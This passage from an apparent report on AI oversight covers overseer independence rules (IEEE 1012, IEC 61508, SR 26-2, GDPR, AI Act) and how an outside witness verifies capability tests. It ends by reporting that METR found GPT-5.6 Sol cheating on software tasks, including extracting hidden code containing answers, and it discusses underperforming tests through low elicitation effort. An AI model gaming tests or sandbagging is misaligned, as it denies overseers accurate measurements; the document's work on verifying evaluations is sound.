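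In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

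An employer who checks only that reviewers open every file and spend long enough on it can miss loafing. For *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin asked people to search circuit boards for defects, and gave some of them boards that a robot had already inspected. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) reports that on the five occasions compared, people working after the robot found an average of 3.3 defects, against 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups inspected almost the whole surface, took their time and rated their effort as high.

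High-hazard industries nevertheless rely heavily on two-person checks. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, observe that people remain confident in such checks despite a lack of supporting evidence. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a newsletter for hospitals, says double checks reduce medication errors by about 30% and calls them a relatively weak measure. The 30% figure is close to the 35% in the table for a correlation of 0.5, although the cause could be inattention rather than shared assumptions.

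The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An overseer who leaves the checking to her partner needs to know that her employer will measure her own catch rate, but measurement will not help one who checks carefully and has the same blind spots as her partner. The objection about divided responsibility is therefore mainly a reason to make each overseer answer for her own results. The objections about knowledge and speed are harder to meet and are good reasons to keep somebody close to the work.

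### Designing oversight around distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and divided powers guard against the possibility that officials are untrustworthy. Laux focuses mainly on public bodies but thinks the approach may also be relevant to companies.

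Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is final, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Six principles are meant to guard against failures by both groups:

| Principle | What it involves | Effect Laux expects |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Testing whether overseers can do the job | Better competence and incentives |
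| Periodical mandates | Rotating auditors | Better incentives, possibly less competence |
| Collective decisions | Having several people decide | Better incentives, uncertain gain in competence |
| Limited powers | Having oversight bodies check one another | Better incentives, uncertain gain in competence |
| Accountability | Appeals, and liability for negligent oversight | Better competence and incentives |
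| Transparency | Publishing how oversight works and how well overseers perform | Better competence and incentives |

The justification argument has the best support, because studies often find that overseers fail. The accountability argument fits the finding that people work harder when they expect individual feedback. But feedback is much milder than the liability Laux has in mind, and an overseer who fears a lawsuit might flag everything.

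Rotating auditors looks weaker. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and its regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. False reporting was common anyway, presumably because the plant still chose the next auditor. Rotation probably works only if someone other than the client chooses.

Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could be effective. In Gujarat, competition helped push the price of audits below the cost of doing them honestly, because the firms buying them wanted clean reports. Competition rewards accuracy only when the buyer wants it, so a regulator or a central fund would have to buy the oversight.

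Laux seems too confident that collective decisions improve incentives. A jury of twelve is harder to corrupt than a single juror, but the monitoring experiments show that members of a group can also be tempted to leave the work to each other. Working in teams of four did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest; the whole team depended on the same client.

Laux also questions the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. If the aim is greater competence, Laux would add a third person, because two are almost always too few to pool their judgments. That is a fair point about majority voting, but under the Act either person can block the match. Suppose each reviewer independently fails to spot 30% of false matches. Two reviewers who must both agree let 9% through, while a majority vote among three lets 21.6% through. But the vote would also reject fewer true matches, so the better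 rule depends on which mistake does more harm. Where a false match could lead to an arrest, a veto seems safer.

Distrust of overseers can also draw attention away from the conditions they work in. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A competent, well-motivated overseer may still defer to a system because its screen is confusing or her caseload is unmanageable, and a more independent replacement would face the same problems.

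Shared assumptions also do not fit neatly into Laux's scheme, since two able and honest reviewers can still overlook the same errors. Laux comes closest to the problem when discussing diverse groups, whose members' individual biases may cancel out. That kind of diversity would lower ρ in the formula for two reviewers, and an organisation can look for it among its own staff as well as outside.

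## How much separation do existing rules demand?

Most existing rules let an organisation's own staff check work they did not do themselves. An outside body is necessary mainly where a failure could kill many people or where the law requires third-party certification. None of the rules in this section was written for someone who watches an AI system minute by minute, so applying them to overseers takes some judgment.

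### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The most detailed definition of independence comes from software engineering. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2005), covers verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and does what its users need. An annex to the 2004 edition divides independence into three kinds.

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem it is supposed to solve. They also use their own test tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they test it first, because an error in the tool could hide an error in the software.

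Managerial independence means the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the developers and the project's managers. They decide what, how and when to test, and they can send their findings to the managers without the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so their money cannot be diverted when a project runs late.

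These kinds of independence match the problems with closeness fairly well. Technical independence helps against shared assumptions and leniency towards one's own work, and managerial independence helps a junior checker who has to contradict a senior colleague. Financial independence deals with money, but the annex applies it only to the checkers' budget. A company could protect that budget and still pay each checker a bonus when the product ships.

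Few projects have all three kinds in full, so the annex describes five common arrangements:

| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the project's main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
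| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, mainly checking that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

According to IEEE, regulations generally require the classical form for software whose failure could kill people. The modified form suits software one level less critical. The annex is only informative, so a company can ignore it and still follow the rest of the standard. IEEE (2012) kept the annex when it extended the standard to whole systems and hardware, and the current edition dates from 2024.

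IEEE's scheme uses "embedded" for the developer's own employees, who have hardly any independence. The outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies are closer to its "integrated" form, though they too could be called embedded. The integrated form gives up some technical independence in return for faster feedback. Developers can correct an error within days, but the evaluators may start to see the system as the developers do.

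### More separation for greater harm

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, requires assessors to be more independent when the possible harm is greater. One such system is a controller that shuts down a machine when someone reaches into it. In a functional safety assessment, one or more people must judge whether the system is as safe as it needs to be. They must complete an assessment before the hazard exists, which here means before anyone switches on the machine.

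A late draft of the first edition by the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (1997), gives the scale:

- If a failure could cause a minor injury, an independent person is enough.
- If it could cause serious permanent injury or one death, the assessor should be an independent person or an independent department, depending on the design.
- If it could kill several people, an independent department or an independent organisation should do the assessment. One independent person is not enough.
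- If it could kill very many people, only an independent organisation will do.

Where the scale offers a choice, the more independent option is better if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design is complex, novel or unstandardised. Many AI systems fit this description, so their assessors would usually need the higher level. But the levels are recommendations, and a company can choose a lower one if it explains why. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide, reproduces the table from the 2010 edition, which has the same three levels.

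The definitions require less separation than the word "independent" suggests. In a companion part of the draft, IEC (1997) defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities under assessment and without direct responsibility for them, so a colleague in the same office could qualify. An independent organisation must have separate management and other resources, but it can belong to the same company. A small firm, however, may have to hire outsiders to find even one independent person.

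The standard also gives assessors access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. The FAA's officials lacked such access with the 737 MAX. But the managers responsible for safety in the work being assessed must approve the assessment plan, so they can argue about its scope before the assessment begins. Under IEEE's version of managerial independence, the checkers would decide the scope themselves.

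A third edition of the standard is close; voting on it ended on 13 November 2026. An earlier draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a mandatory annex with separate independence tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The new edition also clarifies how the standard applies to AI, which it treats as a class of software. But according to the summary from IEC (2026), the AI-related requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis, so the new edition is unlikely to set a special level of independence for AI.

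### Checkers on the payroll

Banks have the most settled practice of checking their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and for smaller ones whose models expose them to unusual risk. It covers traditional statistical models and some AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts which borrowers will default.

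The regulators left out generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect each bank to determine the controls through its own risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticises them for leaving bankers to work this out alone. The gap may not last, because the regulators plan to request information on both kinds of AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

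Under SR 26-2, the experts who provide effective challenge can be employees or outsiders, and the guidance does not prescribe whom they report to. It does warn about conflicts of interest when developers and validators have different incentives. Where internal audit is involved, its job is generally to judge whether the validators' work is rigorous, without repeating it.

The regulators also state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. This is only partly right, because the Gujarat trial suggests that structure can determine how rigorous a review is. A separate department would still achieve little if its staff did not understand the model. Banks may be able to rely on looser structures because government examiners also inspect them, some from permanent offices inside the largest banks. A hospital or an employer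 that copied the guidance would usually have no such examiner.

The GDPR has a stricter model for an insider, the data protection officer. She monitors whether an organisation obeys data protection law, advises it, and is the regulator's contact. She can be an employee or a contractor. The organisation may not instruct her on how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management.

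A data protection officer may have other duties, provided they do not create a conflict of interest. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC, an employee of the German company X-FAB, chaired its works council, which represents the staff. In 2015 he also became data protection officer for X-FAB and several related firms. In 2017 the companies removed him as data protection officer at the request of the state data protection authority. X-FAB argued that the two positions were incompatible.

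The Court did not rule out combining the positions, but it held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties would lead him to determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because he has to review those independently. National courts decide this case by case, based on all the circumstances, including the organisation's structure. According to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*, Norway's data protection authority closely followed this reasoning when it imposed a fine of four million kroner.

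The judgment also covers job security. German law allowed companies to dismiss a data protection officer only for just cause, even when the reason was unrelated to the officer's tasks. The Court accepted this extra protection unless it would keep an officer in the post who could no longer act independently because of a conflict of interest. An organisation that protects its overseers from dismissal would need a similar exception.

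The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and less demanding. It calls on organisations to define and differentiate the roles of people who work with an AI system and people who oversee it, which is more explicit than anything in Article 14. It also calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The framework's companion Playbook, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, suggests using separate testing teams and reviewing whether testers have incentives to find problems.

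An organisation can satisfy NIST's provision on assessors without hiring an outsider. The assessor could be someone who never wrote code for the system but managed the project or promised the system to customers, and that person may have more to lose from a bad result than the developers do. The provision may change, because NIST's *Measure*, part of the Playbook, carries a notice that the framework is under revision.

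### Outside certifiers

The AI Act is much stricter with the notified bodies that certify some high-risk systems. *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and any other operator (a term the Act defines broadly) with an economic interest in the system.

The body, its top management and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using any high-risk AI system, including those they are not assessing. The body may, however, use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. They also may not do anything that might conflict with their independence, particularly consultancy. A firm that helped a provider write its technical documents, for example, could not then certify the system.

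The article also requires a notified body to always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI, and to be able to judge work it gives to subcontractors. The staffing requirement may be hard to meet, because many people with that experience work for companies that build or use high-risk systems and would have to leave those jobs before joining a notified body.

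Article 31 does not deal with the notified body's fee. The provider normally chooses the body and pays it, as the Gujarat factories did with their auditors. Authorities can withdraw a notified body's status, but a similar threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who checks | Whom they report to | Who pays | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012, classical form | A separate organisation | Project managers and developers at the same time | A budget holder outside the development organisation | Nothing directly; the managers decide |
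| IEC 61508, highest level | A separate organisation, possibly in the same company | Not fixed | Not fixed, but the assessors' resources must be separate | Nothing directly; they can recommend rejection |
| SR 26-2 | Objective experts, in-house or outside | The bank decides | The bank | Whatever their standing in the bank allows |
| GDPR, data protection officer | An employee or contractor | The highest level of management | The organisation she monitors | Nothing directly; she can advise managers and cooperate with the regulator |
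| AI Act, Article 31 | An outside body | The provider, with notice to authorities of refusals and withdrawals | Normally the provider | The certificate, which it can refuse, suspend or withdraw |
| NIST framework | Staff who were not front-line developers, or independent assessors | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |

The "who pays" column is the weakest. Only IEEE's classical form takes control of the money away from the developers.

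The last column of the table contains almost as little. A notified body can keep a system off the market, but none of these checkers has a formal power to halt a running system or overturn a single output. The AI Act gives that power to overseers but does not require them to be independent. In practice, the people furthest from the work have the least immediate control over it, because someone who can intervene quickly usually has to be close by. An organisation therefore cannot simply copy one row of the table for its overseers.

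### Which rule suits which role?

**The real-time overseer** has most in common with the data protection officer. Both are usually insiders who know the work, and both may have to tell a superior something unwelcome. Protection from dismissal and penalties would help a hiring manager who is afraid to override scores, and it fits the EDPS's advice on reprisals. The *X-FAB* test is also useful because it would let a manager both use and oversee a tool, but would count against her if she had chosen the tool and decided how much weight to give its scores.

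Data protection officers are a poor match in other ways. They work over months and cannot stop anything, while an air traffic controller may have to override a tool within minutes. Copying the ban on instructions in full would also do harm, because the employer could no longer set the overseer's threshold for flagging outputs. It seems best to let employers give general rules, but forbid them to dictate an overseer's decision in a particular case or punish the overseer for an honest one.

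The IEEE and IEC scales would require more separation, but they are designed for people who assess a system and then report on it. A separate organisation would struggle to check every head scan as it came in, and the radiologist would still have to read it herself.

**The internal validator** corresponds closely to the expert who provides effective challenge under SR 26-2. The bank guidance is useful in practice because it covers models that an organisation buys. Like most deployers of AI, a bank may never see a vendor's code or training data, but it is still supposed to learn how the model works and compare its outputs with what later happens.

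The guidance lets the bank choose the structure, and a deployer under pressure will tend to choose one that suits it. Managerial independence, as IEEE defines it, would fill much of this gap with little added burden. The validator would choose what to test and send the results to senior management without anyone's approval. If a system has a single buyer inside the organisation, such as a head of recruitment, the validator should be independent of that buyer as well as of the vendor. The buyer is the more immediate threat to the validator's independence, since the two may meet every week.

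**The certifier** already has its own rule in Article 31. Separating it from providers makes sense because the public relies on a certificate without seeing the evidence. A certifier that also sold advice to providers would have an incentive to please them. The fee creates a similar incentive, which could be weakened by paying certifiers from a central fund and assigning them at random, as in Gujarat.

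A larger problem is that most high-risk systems never go to a certifier. Under Article 43 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), providers of the systems listed in Annex III generally assess their own compliance. Only the biometric systems on that list may need a notified body. Recital 125 justifies self-assessment, at least for an initial phase, on the grounds that certifiers' experience lies in product safety. That is a fair practical point, but self-assessment reaches only the internal form on IEEE's scale at best. On IEC's scale, the provider's assessors would need their own management and resources if a failure could kill very many people. The Act does not require providers to separate their assessors in this way.

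### A hospital triage tool

Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day. An AI tool from an outside vendor reads each patient's symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and medical history, and proposes one of five urgency levels. A triage nurse accepts or changes the proposed level, and the final level determines how long the patient waits.

Emergency patient triage is on the AI Act's Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk. Its provider can assess it without a notified body unless it is also a medical device. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

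The scale in IEC 61508 is a useful guide to how much independence the hospital should want, although the standard isn't written for clinical software. One wrongly ranked patient could die in the waiting room, which points to an independent person or department. A department would be the better choice because the technology is new.

That may still be too low, because the tool can repeat the same mistake. The hospital sees 73,000 patients a year. If the tool ranks one in 2,000 dangerously low, that makes about 36 patients, and if the nurses catch 70% of them, about 11 will wait too long. Several of them could die, and other hospitals may use the same tool. If the hospital counts the total harm from the fault rather than the harm from each failure, the scale requires an independent department or organisation, with an organisation preferable because the tool is new.

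The triage nurse can be the real-time overseer, even though she also uses the tool. She has the patient in front of her and can notice when someone looks much sicker than the numbers indicate. The senior doctor on shift can also be the overseer, and should have the authority to switch the tool off and return to manual triage.

A quality officer who reads the records the next morning cannot be the real-time overseer, because her review comes too late. The vendor's engineer cannot fill the role either, because an engineer may notice that the tool has stopped receiving blood pressure readings but cannot examine patients. The head of the department is a doubtful choice if she bought the tool and is responsible for waiting times. She could still treat patients and override individual levels, but she should not be the only person who can stop the tool, or the one who decides whether a nurse's overrides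 were justified.

A clinical safety officer could act as the **internal validator**, with help from a statistician, if both work in a quality department that reports to the medical director and has its own budget. They would compare the tool's urgency levels with patients' later outcomes, which doesn't require the vendor's code. For instance, they could check how many patients the tool ranked as minor cases ended up in intensive care.

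The informatics manager who adjusted the tool's settings could not validate it, because she would be judging her own decisions. The triage nurses should give evidence about the tool's mistakes, but they should not validate it either, since validation includes checking how often they were right to override it. The vendor's staff have an obvious interest in the result.

The hospital's data protection officer should keep to the data protection questions and not serve as the validator. The law already protects her from pressure, but she probably lacks the clinical knowledge. If the validator also helps decide which patient data the hospital uses to recalibrate the tool, the officer would be shaping methods that she has to review, which is the conflict the CJEU described.

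A small hospital may have nobody who is both competent and uninvolved. It could share a validator with neighbouring hospitals or hire one, as IEC expects of small firms. The hospital or group of hospitals should pay the validator, and the vendor should have no say in the choice.

If the tool is a medical device that needs a certificate, a notified body must issue it. A consultancy that helped the vendor prepare its documents would fail the test in Article 31, and so would a rival vendor or a university hospital that helped develop the tool. The hospital's own validator could not certify the tool either, because her employer uses it, though her results would be useful to the notified body.

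If the tool is not a medical device, it may have no outside certifier. The hospital should then ask the vendor who assessed the tool, whom they report to, and whether their pay depends on sales. It could also make an independent assessment a condition of the contract, which would be easier for a large hospital group than for a single hospital.

The hospital still has to decide what happens when the validator wants to suspend the tool and the head of the department wants to keep using it. None of the rules in the table gives an internal validator the power to suspend a tool. A sensible policy would let her restrict it at once, for example by requiring nurses to triage chest pain without it, until the medical director hears both sides and decides in writing.

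## What does observing and verifying a test involve?

A hospital that asks its vendor who assessed a triage tool will probably get a test report. Even if the assessors were independent, the report may describe an older version of the tool, leave out a failed run, or rely on scores that nobody checked. An outsider can look for these problems by reading the report, watching the test, repeating it, or running a different one.

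### Four ways to check a test

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes testing as measuring particular characteristics of a system by a specified, repeatable procedure. A test can therefore go wrong if the procedure measures the wrong thing or the testers don't follow it.

Reading the developer's test report is a good way to find a poor procedure. A biologist may notice, for example, that an exam tests a model's textbook knowledge rather than its ability to help with dangerous laboratory work. But she sees only what the developer wrote down. A witness to the test can also check whether the testers used the right version of the model and kept the runs that went badly. Repeating the test shows whether the result came from chance or a mistake in running the test, although a flawed procedure will usually produce the same flawed result again. An outsider who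 designs her own test avoids the developer's assumptions and may find problems the developer never looked for.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, sorts outside assessments by their purpose:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own assessment. The outsider reviews its methods, reviews the reasoning that leads from its results to a safety claim, or repeats some of its tests.
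- **Robustness** examines the same safety claims by other methods, which the outsider chooses. It includes deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards.
- **Supplementation** gives the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who design a test for it.

Supplementation can improve a test a great deal, but it is not a check on the developer. The specialists helped produce the evidence, so someone else should verify it.

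The Forum's scheme surprisingly omits witnessing. The Forum concedes that reviewing methods on paper cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when the test runs. Repeating the test can catch them, but that requires a near-identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the Forum says outsiders often have trouble getting all of these. A witness can catch some of these mistakes with fewer resources.

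Accounting also offers support for observing tests. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows accounting's distinction between an audit, which examines outcomes, and assurance, which also examines the process behind them. The paper's method relies mainly on interviews and documents, so it supports examining the process in general rather than witnessing tests in particular.

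The four methods get stronger roughly in the order given, but only if the outsider has enough time and information. Someone with three days and no documents may well run a worse test than the developer did, and might have learned more by watching the developer's test.

### What a notified body may do

*Annex VII* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, sets out how a notified body assesses a high-risk system. The body starts with the provider's technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. The documentation must include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

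If this evidence is not enough, the body can require the provider to supply more or to carry out further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable means has proved insufficient.

That order protects trade secrets, and a body can presumably test a system through its ordinary interface without seeing the parameters. However, the body would find it harder to confirm through the interface that the model it tested is the one the provider will sell.

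Annex VII requires providers to give the notified body access to the premises where they design, develop and test their systems. The body could use a visit to watch a test, although the annex never mentions witnessing. The body also conducts periodic audits, during which it may run additional tests of certified systems.

| Method | Frontier Model Forum's function | Power under Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
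| Reading the report | Confirmation, by reviewing methods and reasoning | Examine the documentation, logs and data |
| Witnessing the test | Not listed | Enter the premises where testing takes place |
| Repeating the test | Confirmation, by replication | Require further tests, or carry them out itself |
| Running a different test | Robustness | Carry out its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory |

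The 2026 amendments did not change Annex VII, but they changed who arranges some of the tests. They make the EU's AI Office responsible for certain systems that need outside certification, including many built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns a notified body to test these systems on its behalf. The provider still pays that body but no longer chooses it, which removes one of the incentives behind the false audits in Gujarat.

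According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, a notified body's designation must now also state which types of system the body may assess, and it cannot assess other types.

### Before the run

In software and defence contracts, the buyer often sends a representative to watch the acceptance test before taking delivery. The same procedure works for a language model with some adjustments. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its new model can complete at least 20% of a set of long software tasks without help, so the developer would prefer a low score. The test has 100 tasks, and the model attempts each one ten times.

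The witness and the developer first agree on the pass criteria in writing. They decide what counts as completing a task, how many attempts the model gets, how to treat an attempt in which it cheats, and what score triggers the safeguards. If they leave any of this open, the developer can settle it later in whichever way gives the result it wants.

Researchers call this preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, recommends it in its 2026 best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide recommends approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before anyone starts working with the model. It mainly covers automatically graded tests of ability and leaves tests of AI agents to other documents, though it notes that many of its practices suit agents too.

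Next, the witness confirms that the version being tested is the version people will use. With ordinary software, she can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file is altered. The equivalent file for a language model is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. A few more days of training produce a different checkpoint, which may behave differently.

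The witness should record the host and its settings along with the checkpoint's hash, because the same checkpoint can perform differently depending on how a company runs it. The International Network warns that some hosts offer a version with materially different abilities, for instance because they compress the model to save money or let it read less text at once.

She then checks the data, settings and tools, and several of these matter much more for a language model than for ordinary software:

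- **Test questions.** A model that saw the tasks in training may score higher than it would on new ones. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk.
- **Safeguards.** With safeguards on, a refusal shows that the protection works but may hide what the model is able to do. With safeguards off, the test measures ability but not how the public version will respond. The developer needs two tests if it wants to make both claims.
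- **Effort.** Evaluators can draw out more of a model's ability with better prompts, better tools and more time to reason, which they call capability elicitation. A developer that wants a low score only has to try less hard, so the witness asks for a record of every prompt and setting it tried.
- **The grader.** Another language model often marks the answers. The witness can give it a few answers she knows to be right and a few she knows to be wrong, and see how it marks them.

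If testers refine their prompts on the final test questions, the prompts may work only on those questions. The Network suggests using two to five items for early experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final test, which nobody should look at beforehand. In the example, the developer would tune its prompts on other tasks and keep the 100 tasks for the final test.

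### During the run

The witness watches the testers start the run, confirms that the agreed settings have loaded, and then tracks how many attempts have started, finished and crashed. Each attempt produces a transcript, a full record that includes what the model wrote and which tools it used. No one can read 1,000 transcripts as they appear, so she opens some at random. She does this because a model that has misread its instructions looks much the same in the totals as one that cannot do the task.

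Testers normally begin with small runs to find bugs. The Network advises them to label every log as belonging to a debugging run, a development run or the final test. The witness should make sure the testers attach the label before they see the score. Otherwise, they could easily label a final run as a debugging run because it went badly.

The witness logs every deviation and stoppage with the time, the reason and the name of the person who decided what to do. A deviation doesn't necessarily spoil a test. For example, if a network failure ends 40 of the 1,000 attempts, the testers can reasonably run those 40 again. But the witness has to list them before anyone knows their scores, so that the developer cannot add a few successful attempts it would prefer not to count.

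The witness should avoid helping with the test. Once she suggests a better prompt or a fix for a broken tool, she is partly watching her own work, which reintroduces the leniency that an outsider is meant to prevent.

### After the run

The witness recomputes the result from the raw records instead of copying it from the developer's summary. If the model made 1,000 attempts, she checks that there are 1,000 results and adds up the scores herself. She needs the logs of the model doing the tasks and the separate logs of the grader marking them. The Network recommends keeping both sets of logs, along with the model version, the exact version of the test code and the settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without those details.

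Reruns need strict control because a language model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose the model's true success rate is somewhat above 20%, but one run in five scores below 20% by luck. A developer that runs the test five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one favourable result. The witness should therefore insist that the developer record the reason for each rerun before starting it, and that the report include every result.

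The same variation complicates an outsider's attempt to repeat the test. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. If the original result was 17%, a repeat that gives 18% confirms it. The two sides should agree beforehand on how large a gap would count against the original result.

Finally, the witness signs a statement of what she did and did not check. For example, she might write that she watched the launch and six of the 30 hours, chose and re-graded 60 transcripts, and did not examine the training data. If she only signed under "test witnessed", a reader could assume that she had checked everything.

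Evaluators who run their own tests can do the same. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, listed what OpenAI had provided for its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an API (a connection to the company's servers), and received the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. It also stated that it had focused on the model's capabilities rather than on whether the model's goals were safe.

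### How many transcripts to re-grade

Re-grading a random sample tells the witness how far she can trust the automatic grader. If e is the true share of wrong grades, the chance that n random transcripts contain no wrong grade is (1 − e)ⁿ. She wants to know how large e could be before a clean sample became implausible. Setting that chance at 5%, the usual standard for 95% confidence, gives:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

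With 60 transcripts and no discrepancies, an error rate of up to about 4.9% remains possible.

| Transcripts re-graded without a discrepancy | Error rate still possible | Work at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 10 hours |
| 149 | 2.0% | 25 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 50 hours |

The sample of 299 in the last row is expensive to check, but it can be worth the money when a score is close to the threshold, which here is 20%. Suppose the grader reports that the model succeeded in 17% of its attempts. An error rate of 4.9% means up to 49 wrong grades out of 1,000. If all 49 were successes marked as failures, the true score would be 21.9%, and the developer would have to add the extra safeguards. After 299 clean transcripts, the highest the true score could plausibly be is about 18%, which is below the threshold. If the reported score had been 5%, a sample of 60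 would have been plenty.

If the witness disagrees with one grade out of 60, the highest plausible error rate rises to about 7.7%. To bring it down to 1%, she would need to check 473 transcripts and find no more than one discrepancy.

The calculation holds only if she picks the sample herself, at random, after the run. She should also grade each transcript before looking at the automatic grade, to guard against automation bias. The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the whole, so with only 1,000 transcripts in total it somewhat overstates the remaining uncertainty.

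Random samples often miss rare but serious problems. If one transcript in 1,000 shows the model doing something alarming, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. The witness should therefore also pick out unusual cases, such as a success on a task that the model failed nine times. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice in replication, where assessors usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The witness has to keep the unusual cases out of the calculation because she did not choose them at random.

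### What access each check needs

An outsider can carry out these checks only if the developer lets her. The most detailed account of access comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, and propose three levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators can ask the model questions and read its answers. This may suit a minor update.
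- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This may suit a release with significantly greater abilities.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine the model's internal activity in full and train it further. This may suit a very large jump in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

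The levels describe what people need to run tests of their own. Someone who verifies the developer's test needs a different mixture:

| Check | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Pass criteria | The draft test plan, before the run |
| Version | A hash of the checkpoint, computed in front of her, and the records of what the company deploys |
| Safeguards | The list of active safeguards; for tests of ability, a version without them |
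| Effort | A history of the prompts and settings that the developer tried |
| The run | A seat in the room or a live view of the logs |
| The score | Full transcripts, the grader's instructions and its logs |
| A repeat of the test | A near-identical model, exact prompts, scoring rules and computing power |
| A different test | At least black-box access, and more for methods that study the model's internals |

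Most of these items are records, so a witness can do her job well with hardly any access to the model's internals. She may need no more model access than AL1 provides, but far more information. Companies could find witnessing easier to accept for this reason, since test logs reveal less than the model's weights. Logs can still contain sensitive material, and Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and rooms where outsiders read documents on site.

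Time is often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Re-grading 299 transcripts would take one person a whole working week, leaving her no time to run her own tests.

When outsiders cannot observe something themselves, they can ask the developer for a written account of it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Written answers are much weaker evidence than direct observation because they depend on the developer's honesty and knowledge. But others can later prove a written answer false, which gives the developer a reason to be careful.

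### When the model cheats

A witness can follow the whole procedure and still not get a usable result, because the model itself may break the rules. This happened to METR with GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its "50% time horizon". A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

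GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
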